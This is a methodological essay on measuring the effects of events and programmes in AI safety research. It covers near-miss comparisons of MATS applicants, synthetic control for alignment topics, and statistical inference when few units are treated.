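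Citations to the outsiders' own papers would be a risky outcome to measure. The Next Web's *DeepMind’s new research restrictions threaten AI innovation, warns Iris.ai CEO* (2025) points out that other laboratories could get more attention if DeepMind publishes less. Groups that never relied on DeepMind might gain the most, which would make the heavy users' loss look larger than it was.

Six months is also much shorter than the interruptions in either war, so the effect may be too small to find. A delay of that length could still show how soon others would have made the same discoveries. Suppose DeepMind held back 60 finished papers for six months, and outsiders independently published the main results of 12 of them during that time. For those 12, a fifth of the total, immediate publication would have brought the result forward by less than six months. DeepMind would have to disclose when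 it finished each paper, and the investigator would have to rule out leaks. The embargoed papers may be unusually hard to reproduce, so the share that outsiders match within six months might be higher for the company's ordinary work.

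## What could be learned from applicants who were narrowly accepted or rejected?

Programmes that train AI safety researchers, and funders that award grants in rounds, usually score their applicants, then accept some and reject the rest on a known date. Comparing the later careers of people who narrowly got in with those of people who narrowly missed can show what a place or a grant adds. Training programmes turn people away every few months, so this comparison can be repeated, unlike the one-off dissolution of a company's safety team. There are also far more applicants than departures or dissolutions. MATS, a fellowship that pairs new safety researchers with experienced mentors, had about 2,200 applicants for summer 2026 and offered places to about 120, according to an unsigned analysis that seems to be by MATS (2026).

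### What the programmes publish

A 2026 audit of 17 talent programmes, including MATS, BlueDot Impact and AI Safety Camp, found that none had published a comparison of its participants with rejected applicants or any other group. None had set its measures of success before a cohort started, and only two gave a response rate for the survey behind their claims. BlueDot, for example, says 25% of its graduates find "impactful roles" within six months, but doesn't define an impactful role or say how many graduates it counted.

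Some unpublished evaluations may be better. Ryan Kidd of MATS says that Coefficient Giving (formerly Open Philanthropy) has investigated MATS's impact in detail. ML4Good, which was not one of the 17 programmes, responded to the audit by publishing an assessment that includes a response rate and costs, and says it aims to add a comparison group for its next cohort.

The usual evidence is a survey of former participants. A 2025 MATS survey received 123 replies, and according to the write-up, successful alumni were more likely to answer. The write-up's figures also conflict. The share working at AI safety organisations is 50 to 80% or more in the text, depending on the cohort, but 83 to 100% in the table. In an earlier MATS survey, only 46% of alumni replied. At that response rate, if 80% of respondents had safety jobs, the share among all alumni could be anywhere from 37% to 91%.

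Even if every participant answered a survey, they could only guess what would have happened without the programme. The *MATS Winter 2023-24 Retrospective* lists what its 63 scholars might have done that winter without MATS. In the earlier alumni survey, 78% said that their publication "possibly" or "probably" would not have happened without MATS, a figure that combines people who were fairly sure with people who had no idea. Arb Research's external assessment of AI Safety Camp also had no comparison group.

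People aren't very good at judging what a programme did for them. *Are Program Participants Good Evaluators?* (Smith, Whalley and Wilcox, 2020) compared participants' opinions of an American job-training scheme with the results of a randomised trial of it, and found no relationship. Participants' opinions did follow how much their situation had improved since they joined, so they may have been making the same before-and-after comparison that misleads investigators.

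*Can Business Owners Form Accurate Counterfactuals?* (McenKzie, 2018) asked entrants in a business-plan competition how they would have fared with the opposite result. Winners received $50,000 on average, and they overestimated how much the prize had helped their firms survive and grow. Losers were reasonably accurate about whether winning would have kept them in business, but far too optimistic about how much it would have helped them grow. Participants in a trial of grants and training for young people in Africa also accurately judged the effects on their choice of occupation. So alumni might be better at saying whether they would have entered AI safety than at saying how much better a researcher they became, though the winners' mistakes about survival are a reason to doubt even that.

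### How a regression discontinuity works

A regression discontinuity design compares cases just above and just below a cut-off score. Suppose a programme scores applicants out of 100 and accepts everyone with at least 70. The investigator records whether each applicant was working in AI safety 18 months after the decision, including those who were accepted but never took up their place.

Simply comparing the two sides would be misleading, because stronger applicants do better anyway. If each extra point of score raises the chance of a safety job by one percentage point, applicants who average 75 will do 10 points better than those who average 65, even if the programme is useless. The investigator therefore fits a line to the results on each side and measures the gap between the two lines at the cut-off:

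Y = a + τ × D + b × (S − c) + g × D × (S − c) + error

Y is the outcome, S the score, c the cut-off, and D is 1 for accepted applicants and 0 for the rest. The slope is b below the cut-off and b + g above it. The gap between the two lines at the cut-off, τ, is the estimated effect of acceptance. If the programme has no effect, the lines meet at 70 and τ is zero.

This assumes that nothing else changes suddenly at 70. The assumption fails if reviewers raise their favourites from 69 to 71, because the applicants just above the line then include those the reviewers particularly wanted. The usual check is to count the applicants at each score. Having many at 70 and 71 but few at 68 and 69 suggests manipulation. The check needs the original scores, because a ranking has one person in each position whatever the reviewers did. The organisers could also have chosen the cut-off after seeing who would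 fall on each side, so the investigator should find out when they set it.

An evaluator can also check that accepted and rejected applicants near the cut-off had similar records before they applied, and that false cut-offs, such as 60 or 80, produce no gap.

Marginal Revolution's *Regression Discontinuity Works* (2018) describes a paper that compared regression discontinuity with randomised trials in 15 studies, and concludes that the design works very well.

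### The Dutch researchers who just missed a grant

The best model for a study of safety programmes is *The Matthew effect in science funding* (Bol, de Vaan and van de Rijt, 2018). It follows recent PhDs who applied for an early-career grant of €250,000 in the Netherlands. The funder applied a strict cut-off, so every winner scored higher than every loser. The paper compares the two lowest-ranked winners in each competition with the two highest-ranked losers.

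| Later outcome | Narrow losers | Narrow winners |
|---|---|---|
| Applied for a mid-career grant | 40% | 59% |
| Won a mid-career grant | 10% | 26% |
| Full professor by 2018 | 19% | 28% |

After eight years, the narrow winners had collected about €180,000 more in later grants than the narrow losers. That figure excludes the initial €250,000 grant, which would have created a gap by itself. For the same reason, a study of a safety fellowship should exclude papers written during the fellowship.

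The checks supported the comparison. The chance of winning a mid-career grant didn't differ between any other neighbouring ranks, and narrow winners had not published more or been cited more before the competition. But they also didn't publish more or get cited more afterwards, so the grant improved their careers without measurably improving their research. A safety fellowship could do the same. In the 2025 MATS survey, 32 people said the programme had improved their research or technical skills, but 30 said it had strengthened their CV and 21 said it had given them a reference from their mentor. Counting only the jobs people got would not show whether a fellowship had improved their skills or just their credentials.

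Bol and colleagues also found that part of the gap arose because narrow losers stopped applying, although they hadn't left academia or moved abroad. If rejection discourages people, the gap in any near-miss study includes harm to the losers as well as benefit to the winners. Nobody would have been rejected without the programme, so the gap exaggerates what the programme adds.

The effect may also be smaller elsewhere. *The Matthew effect and early-career setbacks in research funding*, a preprint not revised since peer review, repeated the study with 109,624 applications to six funders in Europe and North America. Among all applicants, 26% of those who won early funding later won more, compared with 15% of those who didn't. Among applicants near the cut-off, the figures were 20% and 18%, a gap that chance could explain. Most of these funders had no strict cut-off, so the investigators had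 to estimate one.

In the replication, among applicants near the cutoff who applied again, those rejected earlier had more highly cited work than those accepted. This could be mistaken for a benefit of rejection, but there was no such difference among all applicants near the cutoff. Rejected applicants whose work was going badly had probably given up, so those who applied again were a stronger group. Comparing only the accepted and rejected applicants who now work in AI safety would lead to the same mistake.

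### Where the cut-off is at MATS

A program can score its applicants and still lack a usable cut-off. In 2026 MATS used language models to score applications, and about the top 600 in its main track went on to a final stage, where mentors ranked the applicants they wanted. The score cut-off for reaching that stage wouldn't work for the design, even though it looks ideal.

MATS's *Did the special-advance pathways add value?* reports that no mentor ranked any of the 14 lowest-scoring people who had advanced in the normal way, or any of the 892 rejected applicants in the comparison. Advancing made no difference to anyone near the cutoff, so a study of those applicants would find no effect even if the fellowship were excellent. MATS also advanced people by other routes, including 14 for their coding test results and 133 whom a language model had recommended to particular mentors. The scores also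 look wrong, because the 14 lowest scorers who advanced averaged 0.06 while the rejected applicants averaged 1.78, which is impossible if this score decided who advanced. An investigator would have to resolve that discrepancy first.

The final decision is more promising. MATS made about 120 offers and put about 63 people on a waiting list. An investigator could compare the last applicants each mentor accepted with the first ones that mentor didn't. The two groups are probably quite similar, since information from applications explained only 8 to 34% of the variation in mentors' later ratings, depending on the cohort. But that range covers only people MATS had accepted, and applications might explain more of the variation among all applicants.

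Some rejected applicants apply again. MATS's *10.0 process & design questions* counts 569 returning applicants and 1,638 new ones. Some narrowly rejected applicants will get in later or join another fellowship, but they should stay in the rejected group because persistence may be a sign of talent. The investigator can adjust for later admissions by dividing the gap in outcomes by the gap in attendance. If 95% of narrowly accepted applicants attend MATS at some point, compared with 25% of the narrowly rejected, a 14-point gap in safety jobs implies that attending raises the chance of having a safety job by 14 ÷ 0.70 = 20 points. The adjustment assumes that the decision affects outcomes only through attendance, so it doesn't remove any harm that rejection does by discouraging people.

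### How many applicants are enough?

The waiting list and a similar number of the lowest-ranked offers would give about 60 people on each side. Suppose about half of them end up in AI safety. With the usual 5% false-alarm rate and an 80% chance of detecting a real effect, a simple comparison can detect a difference of

2.8 × √(2 × 0.5 × 0.5 ÷ 60) ≈ 0.26

or 26 percentage points. The fellowship would have to raise the share from 50% to about 76%. A study of this size would miss an effect as big as the 16-point gap in Dutch mid-career grants more than half the time.

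A true discontinuity estimate needs more people than a randomised trial, because accepted applicants also have higher scores, and the investigator has to separate the effect of acceptance from the effect of the score. In the simplest case, with scores in a bell curve centred on the cut-off, it takes 2.75 times as many people. Using data from four education studies, Deke and Dragoset found in *Statistical Power for Regression Discontinuity Designs in Education* that it took 9 to 17 times as many schools or students. The main reason real studies need more than the simplest case, as a World Bank blog post explains, is that investigators discard people too far from the cut-off, typically about half the sample.

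| Method | Applicants needed to detect 26 points | To detect 10 points |
|---|---|---|
| Simple comparison | 120 | about 780 |
| Discontinuity, simplest case | 330 | about 2,200 |
| Discontinuity, 9 times a trial | 1,080 | about 7,100 |
| Discontinuity, 17 times a trial | 2,040 | about 13,300 |

These are rough guides, and software such as *rdpower* can calculate the number for a particular set of scores. But no safety programme is likely to reach the numbers in the last two rows alone. The audit gives cohorts of 12 to 16 people for LASR Labs and 30 for ARENA. A single programme would have to settle for the simple comparison, where part of any gap may exist because the accepted applicants were better to begin with.

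Pooling applicants from several programmes would help. If each round has six people close enough to the cutoff on each side, 10 rounds would provide the 60 on each side, but detecting a 10-point difference would take about 65 rounds.

The investigator should compare accepted and rejected applicants within each round and then average the differences, because combining all the applicants first can show an effect where there is none. Suppose programme A has 20 narrow acceptances and 10 narrow rejections, and 80% of both groups find safety jobs. Programme B has 10 acceptances and 20 rejections, and 40% of both groups find safety jobs. Neither programme makes any difference, but in the combined data 67% of accepted applicants find safety jobs and only 53% of rejected ones do. An average across programmes also wouldn't tell a funder whether MATS works better than ARENA. The programmes would need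 to share enough information to recognise people who applied to several of them. They would also need a lawful basis for using application scores in research.

### Would someone else have got the job?

Even if acceptance helps people get AI safety jobs, the field gains little when employers would otherwise have hired someone just as good. A comparison of narrowly accepted and rejected applicants can't detect this, and competition for jobs can even distort its estimate of how acceptance affects the applicants themselves.

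Imagine 50 accepted and 50 rejected applicants competing for 50 jobs:

| People who get a job | Without the programme | With the programme |
|---|---|---|
| Accepted applicants | 25 | 30 |
| Rejected applicants | 25 | 20 |
| Total | 50 | 50 |

With the programme, 60% of accepted applicants and 40% of rejected ones get jobs, so the study reports an effect of 20 points. But the accepted applicants' chances rose by only 10 points, from 50% to 60%. The other 10 points come from the rejected applicants' chances falling from 50% to 40%. The number of people working in the field hasn't changed. The field might still be better off if the 30 became better researchers through the training, or if employers used acceptance to find good candidates faster.

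To learn whether hires are replaceable, an investigator has to ask employers. At the time of each hire, they could report who the other finalists were, what they would have done if the successful candidate hadn't applied, and how long the job had been vacant. A more objective test would be to find cases where an employer's first choice dropped out for personal reasons, then measure how long the job took to fill and how well the replacement did. If most of these jobs went quickly to someone equally good, training more junior researchers would add little, but if they stayed empty for months, a programme that produces one more qualified candidate could matter a lot.

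### The programmes' objections

Kidd replies that MATS mainly aims to get talented people into AI safety careers as fast as possible, even if some of them would have got there anyway. That is a reasonable aim, and a comparison group can test whether MATS achieves it. The investigator would record how many months each person took to find a first safety job, and keep people who haven't found one in the data. If MATS only speeds people up, a larger share of the accepted group should have safety jobs after six months, but the rejected group should catch up later. Kidd points out that 10% of alumni said MATS had brought their publication forward by more than six months, and 14% said by one to six months, but these are self-estimates and need checking.

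He also says that most of the benefit of safety work comes from reducing existential risk, which nobody can observe in the near term, and that short-term substitutes could be badly misleading. This is true, and a near-miss study wouldn't change it, but the job and publication figures that programmes already advertise have the same problem. A programme that considers those figures worth publishing has little reason not to publish them for the people it narrowly rejected as well.

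Kidd objects most strongly to randomising places. MATS's mentors are volunteers who want to choose their own fellows, and he fears that giving them weaker ones would waste the time of the scarcest people in the field, when there may be only a few years left before AGI. He adds that the most important results take 6 to 18 months to appear. Programmes could limit a lottery to applicants a mentor can't choose between, which would waste less of mentors' time, but a mentor might still refuse. These objections don't apply to looking up what happened to past applicants, which wouldn't change how anyone chooses fellows.

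Someone who selects participants for ML4Good raised a more serious limitation. This person expects the best three people in a cohort of 15 to have more impact than the other 12 combined, and the best three are never close to the cut-off. The audit's author replied that outstanding applicants are also the most likely to succeed without help. Either could be right, and a near-miss study can't show which, because it measures the effect only on people near the cut-off. Its results could help a funder decide whether to pay for 70 places instead of 60, but they wouldn't show whether paying for the best three participants was worthwhile.

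## What can alignment research be compared with?

A study of a training programme can compare applicants who were narrowly accepted with those who were narrowly rejected, but a study of a lab, a topic or the whole of alignment research has no ready-made comparison group. Alignment is a single field, it has grown much faster than neighbouring fields, and the same few companies and funders are involved in most of it. If an event affected one alignment topic, such as the end of an interpretability team, the best comparison is probably a combination of other alignment and machine-learning topics. There may be no good comparison for an event that affected the whole field.

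### Papers or percentages

Suppose an alignment topic doubles its output after an event, and so does a larger field that the event didn't touch:

| | Before | After | Change in papers | Change in percent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alignment topic | 10 | 20 | +10 | +100% |
| Comparison field | 40 | 80 | +40 | +100% |
| Difference-in-differences | | | −30 | 0 |

An investigator who counted papers would report that the event reduced the topic's output by 30 papers a year, more than it has ever published, while one who used percentage changes would report no effect. Percentages are usually the better choice here, because a boom that brings in students and money tends to add more papers to a big field than to a small one. The investigator can check this by seeing which measure shows that the two fields changed equally in earlier years, when nothing had happened to either. Percentages are less reliable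 when the numbers are tiny, since three extra papers in a topic with nine a year are a rise of a third.

Comparing percentage growth also misleads when alignment was already growing faster than neighbouring fields. For example, a topic might double every year while the comparison field grows by 50%. If a funder withdraws and the topic grows from 100 papers to 160 instead of 200, it has lost 40 papers. But it still grew 10 percentage points faster than the comparison field, so the withdrawal appears to have helped.

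The investigator could subtract the usual 50-point difference in growth and recover the loss of 40. But that assumes the topic would have kept outgrowing its neighbours by the same margin, and small errors in the assumed growth add up quickly. *The Generative AI Gold Rush in Theoretical and Computational Research*, the study of mathematics preprints, makes a simple projection of output from mathematics' growth before ChatGPT. Actual output in 2026 was 36.8% above the projection when the trend started in 2018, and 62.1% above it when the trend started in 2020.

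### The candidates

Synthetic control builds a comparison out of several units. Abadie (2021), who helped invent the method, explains in *Using Synthetic Controls* that investigators want comparison units affected by the same outside shocks as the treated unit, but units that similar are also the most likely to be affected by the event being studied. Every candidate comparison for alignment research has some version of this problem.

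Other machine-learning subfields use the same models as alignment research and publish at many of the same conferences. *Horizontal and Longitudinal Comparisons Among AI Subfields* (Li, Jin and colleagues, 2026) examined five branches of AI using 106,622 papers from 13 leading conferences between 2000 and 2024. In all five, research became more influential and ideas spread faster, but relations with industry differed. Collaboration with companies shrank in machine learning, while research on web search stayed strongly industry-driven and language processing moved towards large projects led by companies. Anything that changed how companies do research would therefore affect these subfields unequally. An investigator would also have to check whether the number of papers in any of these subfields had ever risen and fallen with the number in alignment.

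AI ethics is a useful comparison because it is fairly separate from alignment but attracts similar public attention. In Roytburg and Miller's network of the two communities, only about 17% of coauthor links crossed from one to the other. But companies may fund both from one budget. If a company cuts both at once, comparing them hides the loss to alignment. If it moves money from alignment to ethics, the comparison counts the same money twice, as a loss to alignment and a gain to ethics.

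Computer security was probably a better comparison before 2026. Project Glasswing has since changed what outside security researchers work on, for reasons unrelated to any alignment team. Computer security also overlaps with alignment research, since a paper on attacking a language model can belong to either field.

Safety teams at other companies do the most similar work, but they hire people who leave the team being studied, react to the same scares, and have upheavals of their own. When Abadie and his coauthors studied California's 1988 tobacco-control programme, they left out states that had started large programmes themselves or sharply raised tobacco taxes. By the same rule, a study of OpenAI's Preparedness team should leave out Google DeepMind, which planned to move its own 90-person safety team weeks later.

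The remaining option is to compare the affected topic with alignment topics that the event didn't affect. They share conferences, funders and labelling problems, so the comparison cancels out most of what is peculiar to alignment. The main danger is that researchers switch from the affected topic to the others. New technology can also favour some topics over others, as ChatGPT presumably favoured research on human feedback.

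### Blending several topics

None of these candidates has to match alignment alone. A synthetic control is a weighted average of comparison units, called donors, that together track the treated unit before the event. Let unit 1 be the treated topic, units 2 to J + 1 the donors, and T₀ the last period before the event. The investigator chooses weights w₂ to wⱼ₊₁, none of them negative and all adding up to 1, that make

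Σ (Y₁ₜ − Σ wⱼYⱼₜ)², added up over every period t up to T₀,

as small as possible. The same weights then supply the counterfactual, so the estimated effect in a later period is

Y₁ₜ − Σ wⱼYⱼₜ

Weights that add up to 1 make sense only if the units are on the same scale, so Abadie recommends correcting for size first. In this invented example, each topic's output in 2021 is set to 100, and the event comes at the end of 2023:

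| | 2021 | 2022 | 2023 | 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Treated topic | 100 | 120 | 150 | 160 |
| Topic A | 100 | 110 | 120 | 130 |
| Topic B | 100 | 130 | 180 | 250 |
| Topic C | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| Synthetic control (half A, half B) | 100 | 120 | 150 | 190 |

An equal blend of A and B matches the treated topic exactly in all three earlier years, and C gets no weight. The blend reaches 190 in 2024, so the event lowered the topic by 30 points. A plain average of the three donors would have been 160 in 2024, the same as the treated topic, and the investigator would have found no effect.

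Because the weights are visible, a reader can work out what happens if the event also changed the donors. If it changed donor j by sⱼ, then

estimated effect = true effect − Σ wⱼsⱼ

Suppose 10 of topic A's 130 points in 2024 came from people who had left the treated topic. A's weight is one half, so the counterfactual is 5 points too high and the true loss is 25 points rather than 30. Abadie applies the same reasoning to a study of German reunification, in which synthetic West Germany was 42% Austria, 22% the United States, 16% Japan, 11% Switzerland and 9% the Netherlands. If reunification also hurt Austria's economy, the study understated the harm to West Germany's.

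Investigators can also choose the weights without data from after the event. Abadie points out that they can publish the weights in advance, which stops anyone from trying different blends until one gives an interesting answer. Someone could do this now for the main alignment topics, before the next team closes.

The exact match in the example is weak evidence, because a blend can fit three earlier years by luck and then go wrong. Abadie recommends using a long record from before the event, choosing the weights on the first part and checking them on the rest. An investigator can also test the method by pretending that the event happened earlier. When Abadie ran the analysis as if German reunification had happened in 1980 instead of 1990, synthetic West Germany still tracked the real one through the 1980s, and the gap opened only after 1990.

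Different investigators can also get different answers from the same data. Synthetic controls often match other characteristics as well as past output, and the software assigns a weight to each one. Pickett, Hill and Cowan (2026), in *Synthetic Control Misconceptions*, point out that the standard packages for R and Stata, two popular statistics programs, set these weights differently by default.

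A study of alignment might want to match the shares of papers from companies, universities and non-profits. Because these add up to 100%, investigators usually leave one out. The choice of which to omit doesn't change the predictions of an ordinary regression, but it can matter a lot in matching. In an example with three categories, Pickett and colleagues show that another characteristic gets 28%, 46% or 25% of the total importance, depending on which category the investigator omits. They also warn against choosing the version that fits most closely before the event, because their simulations don't support the idea that the closest fit gives the best estimate.

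### When alignment outgrows every donor

A weighted average can't be higher than its highest member. If alignment has grown faster than every donor, the synthetic control will fall short even before the event being studied, even with all the weight on the fastest-growing donor. This is a likely problem, since the number of safety papers in Silva and Oduro's count grew nearly fortyfold between 2020 and 2025. Abadie advises against using the ordinary method when no weighted average of the donors comes close.

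One way around the problem is to allow a permanent gap between the treated unit and the blend, as Doudchenko and Imbens (2016) propose in *Balancing, Regression, Difference-In-Differences and Synthetic Control Methods*. Suppose the treated topic's figures in the example were each 200 higher, at 300, 320, 350 and then 360. No average of the donors comes near 300 in 2021, but an equal blend of A and B is exactly 200 too low in every year before 2024. Adding 200 to the blend gives a counterfactual of 390 in 2024 and an effect of −30 again.

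*Synthetic Difference in Differences* (2018) develops this idea into a method that weights both the donors and the earlier periods:

effect = (treated after − treated before) − Σ wⱼ × (donor j after − donor j before)

Here "before" is a weighted average of the earlier periods. If 2023 gets all the weight, the example gives (360 − 350) − (½ × 10 + ½ × 70) = −30. Ordinary difference-in-differences weights every donor and every earlier period equally, as the formulas in *Impact of the Availability of ChatGPT on Software Development* (2024) show.

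The method chooses the time weights so that the difference between the weighted earlier periods and the later ones is as similar as possible across the donors. *From Coverage to Consequences* (2025), a study of health after Tennessee cut its Medicaid programme, explains that the method also adds a penalty that spreads weight over more donors. In the California example, Illinois's weight rises from zero in the ordinary synthetic control to 9% in the newer version, while Nevada's stays at about 18%. Spreading the weight makes the estimate depend less on any one donor, but for alignment it would also bring in more fields that the event might have affected.

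The bigger drawback is that the investigator must assume the gap would have stayed the same. If the treated topic had been 200, then 300, then 450 points ahead of the blend, no constant would fit, and the investigator would again have to guess how long alignment's faster growth would have continued. Switching to growth rates may not help. Abadie notes that growth rates are noisier than levels, and that a country's growth can depend on how rich it already is. A research field's growth may likewise depend on its size, since it is much easier to double a field of 34 papers than one of 40,000.

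*The Augmented Synthetic Control Method* (2018) takes a different approach, which is to estimate how far the blend falls short and correct for it. *Probabilistic Causal Panel Analysis* (2026) gives the formula in a compact form:

counterfactual = Σ wⱼYⱼₜ + (m₁ₜ − Σ wⱼmⱼₜ)

where m is the output that a regression, fitted to the donors, predicts from a unit's earlier record. Suppose the treated topic stood at 250 before the event, a fast donor at 200 and a slow donor at 100. Afterwards the fast donor reaches 300 and the slow one 110. The ordinary method puts all the weight on the fast donor and gives a counterfactual of 300. But a straight line through the two donors predicts 300 for a topic that had been at 200 and 395 for one that had been at 250. The correction adds the missing 95, for a counterfactual of 395.

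Giving the fast donor a weight of 1.5 and the slow donor a weight of −0.5 produces the same answer. But with these weights, a chance rise of 20 points in the fast donor raises the counterfactual by 30, and growth in the slow donor lowers it. The answer also depends on the line continuing beyond any donor in the data, which nobody can check. The method therefore penalises weights that are far from the ordinary ones, which would make the correction in this example smaller than 95. It uses negative weights only when no ordinary blend can match the treated unit.

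### The surge in mathematics

The study of mathematics preprints is the best guide to how this works for a research field. It used monthly counts for 20 sections of the arXiv server from January 2018 to August 2026. Eighteen sections served as donors. The study excluded mathematical physics because many of its papers also appear in the mathematics list. It took logarithms of the counts to compare percentage changes and removed the usual seasonal pattern. Physics sections supplied about 87% of the weight, led by astrophysics at 13% and condensed matter at 11%, while computer science supplied 2%.

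They chose the weights using data up to the end of 2025 and then compared the first eight months of 2026 with the blend, which gave the 11.9% excess. The gaps of under 2% in the preceding years are less reassuring than they seem, because the weights were chosen to keep those gaps small. A fairer test is to choose the weights without the year in question:

| Year | Gap over the full year, with the year used to choose the weights | Gap in January–August, with the year held back |
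|---|---|---|
| 2023 | 0.7% | 1.1% |
| 2024 | 1.6% | 1.9% |
| 2025 | −1.9% | −6.6% |
| 2026 | | 11.9% |

The method was off by 6.6% in 2025, a year in which the study identifies no comparable break. The excess in 2026 is still nearly twice that error, and in the opposite direction.

The investigators also ran placebo tests, giving each donor section its own synthetic control and pretending that something had happened to it in January 2026. For each section, they divided the typical gap between the section and its control after that date by the typical gap before it. They excluded four sections that fitted too badly. Mathematics had the largest ratio of the remaining 15, which would happen by chance one time in 15 if every section were equally likely to come first. But the investigators studied mathematics because its output had surged, which gave it a much better chance of coming first than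 a field picked in advance.

The result doesn't depend on any single donor, since removing donors one at a time gave estimates between 11.3% and 13.4%. Other sets of donors and starting years that fitted well gave 9.6% to 14.9%. Restricting the donors to six sections outside physics, including computer science, statistics and economics, gave −3.4%, −0.7% or 11.3%, depending on the starting year. The study excludes these estimates because their errors before 2026 were more than twice those of the main version. Excluding them is reasonable, but the finding then depends on physics being the right comparison for mathematics.

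The 11.9% also does not measure AI's effect on mathematics. AI may have increased output in the donor sections too, and total submissions to the server rose by 26.8% over the year. The comparison removes any increase that mathematics shared with physics. No dated event affected mathematics alone, and the study says it identifies an anomaly, not the share of it that AI caused.

### The same study of alignment

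Alignment has no section on the server. An investigator would have to use a classifier to find its papers, mostly within computer science, and remove them from the donors so that alignment wasn't partly compared with itself. Using conference papers would avoid some of this work, but most conferences would give only one figure a year, whereas the mathematics study had 96 monthly figures before 2026. A longer record might not help much, because the years before ChatGPT may be a poor guide to how alignment would have grown after it.

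Small numbers would make the series noisy. Mathematics had about 5,900 entries a month in 2026. If papers arrive independently, a monthly count of that size typically varies by about 1.3% by chance, and a count of 100 by about 10%.

The choice of donors would be harder too. Physics could stand in for mathematics because the two had grown in similar ways for years. An alignment event is unlikely to affect astrophysics, but astrophysics also doesn't respond to a new language model the way alignment does. Machine learning does respond, but it employs many of the same people. A sensible set of donors might include unaffected alignment topics and several branches of machine learning, but exclude any topic that took in a noticeable number of researchers from the affected one. The investigator could repeat the analysis with and without each kind of donor. If the estimated loss appeared only when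 the donors were other alignment topics, the most likely explanation would be that researchers had switched to those topics.

Most events would still be too small to detect across the whole field. If a leader's departure reduced the number of alignment papers by 1%, a method that can be wrong by 6.6% in a quiet year could not detect it. A change would be easier to detect in a narrow topic that one team dominates. If the team writes half of the papers on a topic and its output falls by 40%, the topic loses 20% of its papers, a bigger gap than the 11.9% excess in mathematics. An investigator should therefore choose the narrowest topic that still has enough papers to count.

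### When a shock reaches everyone

Sometimes there are no unaffected researchers to use as a comparison group. *Persistence Paradox in Dynamic Science* (Bao, Lu and Li, 2026) studies one such case, the rise of deep learning (neural networks with many layers). In December 2012 a neural network called AlexNet achieved a breakthrough in image recognition, and within a few years deep learning had taken over the field. The paper follows 5,359 scientists who had published at the ICML or NeurIPS conferences in the ten years before 2013, and compares those who changed direction with those who kept to their earlier subjects.

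They measured how closely each scientist's papers each year resembled their earlier work, on a scale from 0 to 100. After 2013, staying 10 points closer to earlier work was associated with about 0.28 more papers a year, but those papers ranked about 1.8 percentile points lower for citations. The difference in citations was close to zero until 2015 and then grew. They found no sign that the two kinds of scientist were already diverging before 2013.

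The scientists chose whether to change direction, which makes this a weaker event study than it looks. Those who moved furthest may have had skills that suited deep learning, in which case the others wouldn't have gained as much by following them. The conferences also moved towards deep learning, so the same paper might have earned fewer citations in 2020 than in 2010. Bao and colleagues estimate that the popularity of different topics accounts for about a fifth of the penalty. The number of scientists in the group who published at these conferences also fell, from 1,398 in 2012 to 588 in 2015. If the investigators assume that the work of everyone who left had no impact, the penalty disappears, but they consider that assumption extreme.

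Bao and colleagues also tried something close to an exposure design, in which they ranked scientists by how similar their work had been to deep learning before 2013. Scientists just above the middle of that ranking later published 1.65 papers a year, compared with 1.50 for those just below it, with no clear difference in citations. This is not a regression discontinuity, because nothing changes abruptly at the middle of the ranking. Bao and colleagues write that "[n]one of these delivers an identified causal effect", referring to this comparison and three other supplementary analyses.

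Even if chance had decided who was close to deep learning in 2012, the comparison would have shown only who gained more. A difference of 0.15 papers could mean that deep learning helped both groups but one slightly more, or that it harmed both but one slightly less. The total effect on the field would be the same for everyone in the data, so it would cancel out.

ChatGPT poses the same problem for alignment. Ranking alignment topics by how much they relied on language models before November 2022 could show which ones gained most afterwards, but not how many safety papers there would be today without ChatGPT. The alignment community's influence on AI research as a whole is just as hard to estimate if it reached every branch of the field. Measuring the total would require comparison fields that the community never influenced and that grew as AI research would have grown without it. The community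 has had little influence on physics, but physics is a poor guide to how AI research would have grown.

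## How much can a handful of events prove?

A study of one dissolved safety team covers only one event, even with a perfect comparison group. A team's 200 papers aren't 200 separate pieces of evidence about its dissolution, because anything else that happened at the company that year affected them all.

Suppose a company's safety output typically varies by about 20% a year for reasons that affect all its researchers, such as a product launch or a shortage of computing power. With 200 papers, chance differences in individual papers add variation of about 7%, for a combined variation of about 21%. Ten times as many papers would only reduce the total to 20%. Averaging four similar events at unrelated companies would halve the 21% to about 11%. Averaging across OpenAI's several dissolved teams would help much less, because the same company-wide changes affected them all.

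### Why the usual margin of error is too small

Most difference-in-differences studies use clustered standard errors, which allow for everyone at a company having a good or bad year together. The formula estimates the noise among treated companies from how much their results differ from one another. With only one treated company, there are no differences to measure, so the standard error is calculated as if that company's result contained no noise.

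Alvarez, Ferman and Wüthrich (2025), in *Inference with few treated units*, simulated an event with no effect, using 100 comparison units and between one and five treated ones. A sound test would raise a false alarm 5% of the time, but the usual one did much worse:

| Treated units | False alarms | True variance of the estimate, relative to the formula's figure |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 84% | 99 times |
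| 2 | 35% | 2.9 times |
| 3 | 22% | 1.8 times |
| 4 | 16% | 1.4 times |
| 5 | 15% | 1.3 times |

The problem could be worse in real data, because the simulation gave every unit the same well-behaved noise. Adding comparison companies doesn't solve it, because it comes from the small number of treated companies, not their small share of the total.

### Learning about noise from other companies

In *Inference with "Difference in Differences" with a Small Number of Policy Changes*, Conley and Taber (2011) use comparison groups to estimate how large the noise in the treated group is likely to be, though adding more comparison groups can't remove that noise. When the groups are companies, the investigator measures how far each comparison company departed from the common trend, then checks how often those departures were as large as the treated company's. In their example, on state scholarship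 programmes, the estimated effect was about 0.08, with a 90% range from −0.01 to 0.19, so they couldn't rule out that the programmes had no effect.

The method needs many comparison companies, and it assumes that the treated company is as noisy as the others. A company about to break up a team may well be less stable than its rivals. Small teams' output also varies proportionally more by chance. The yearly paper count varies by about 20% for a team that averages 25 papers a year, and by about 10% for a team that averages 100.

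Ferman and Pinto's correction, which Alvarez and colleagues describe, adjusts for differences in group size. The investigator uses the comparison groups to estimate how noise depends on size, then rescales those groups' departures to the noise expected at the treated group's size. A 12% departure at the team with 100 papers would count as 24% when judging the team with 25, so a 20% fall at the smaller team would no longer look unusual. The correction works only if size, or another recorded factor, explains all the difference in noise.

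Another popular remedy, the wild cluster bootstrap, creates thousands of artificial datasets by randomly keeping or reversing each company's unexplained changes. The investigator checks how often these datasets give a result as extreme as the real one. MacKinnon and Webb (2018), in *Wild Bootstrap Randomization Inference for Few Treated Clusters*, explain that both common versions fail when very few companies are treated. The restricted version assumes there was no effect, so it counts the treated company's whole apparent loss as unexplained. That loss then appears, either kept or reversed, in every artificial dataset, so the real result never looks unusual. *Cluster-Robust Inference* (2022), a practical guide, warns that with one treated group this version may almost never find an effect. The unrestricted version fits the treated company perfectly, so it has no unexplained changes there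 to keep or reverse, and it raises nearly as many false alarms as clustered standard errors do.

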